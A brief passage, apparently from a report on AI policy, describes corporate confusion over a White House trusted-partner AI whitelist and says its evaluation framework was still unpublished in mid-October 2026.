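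Companies were also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted-partner program might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders knew little about how it worked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials compare a new model with what attackers can already use, as Anthropic asked them to in June, or judge it by its abilities alone.
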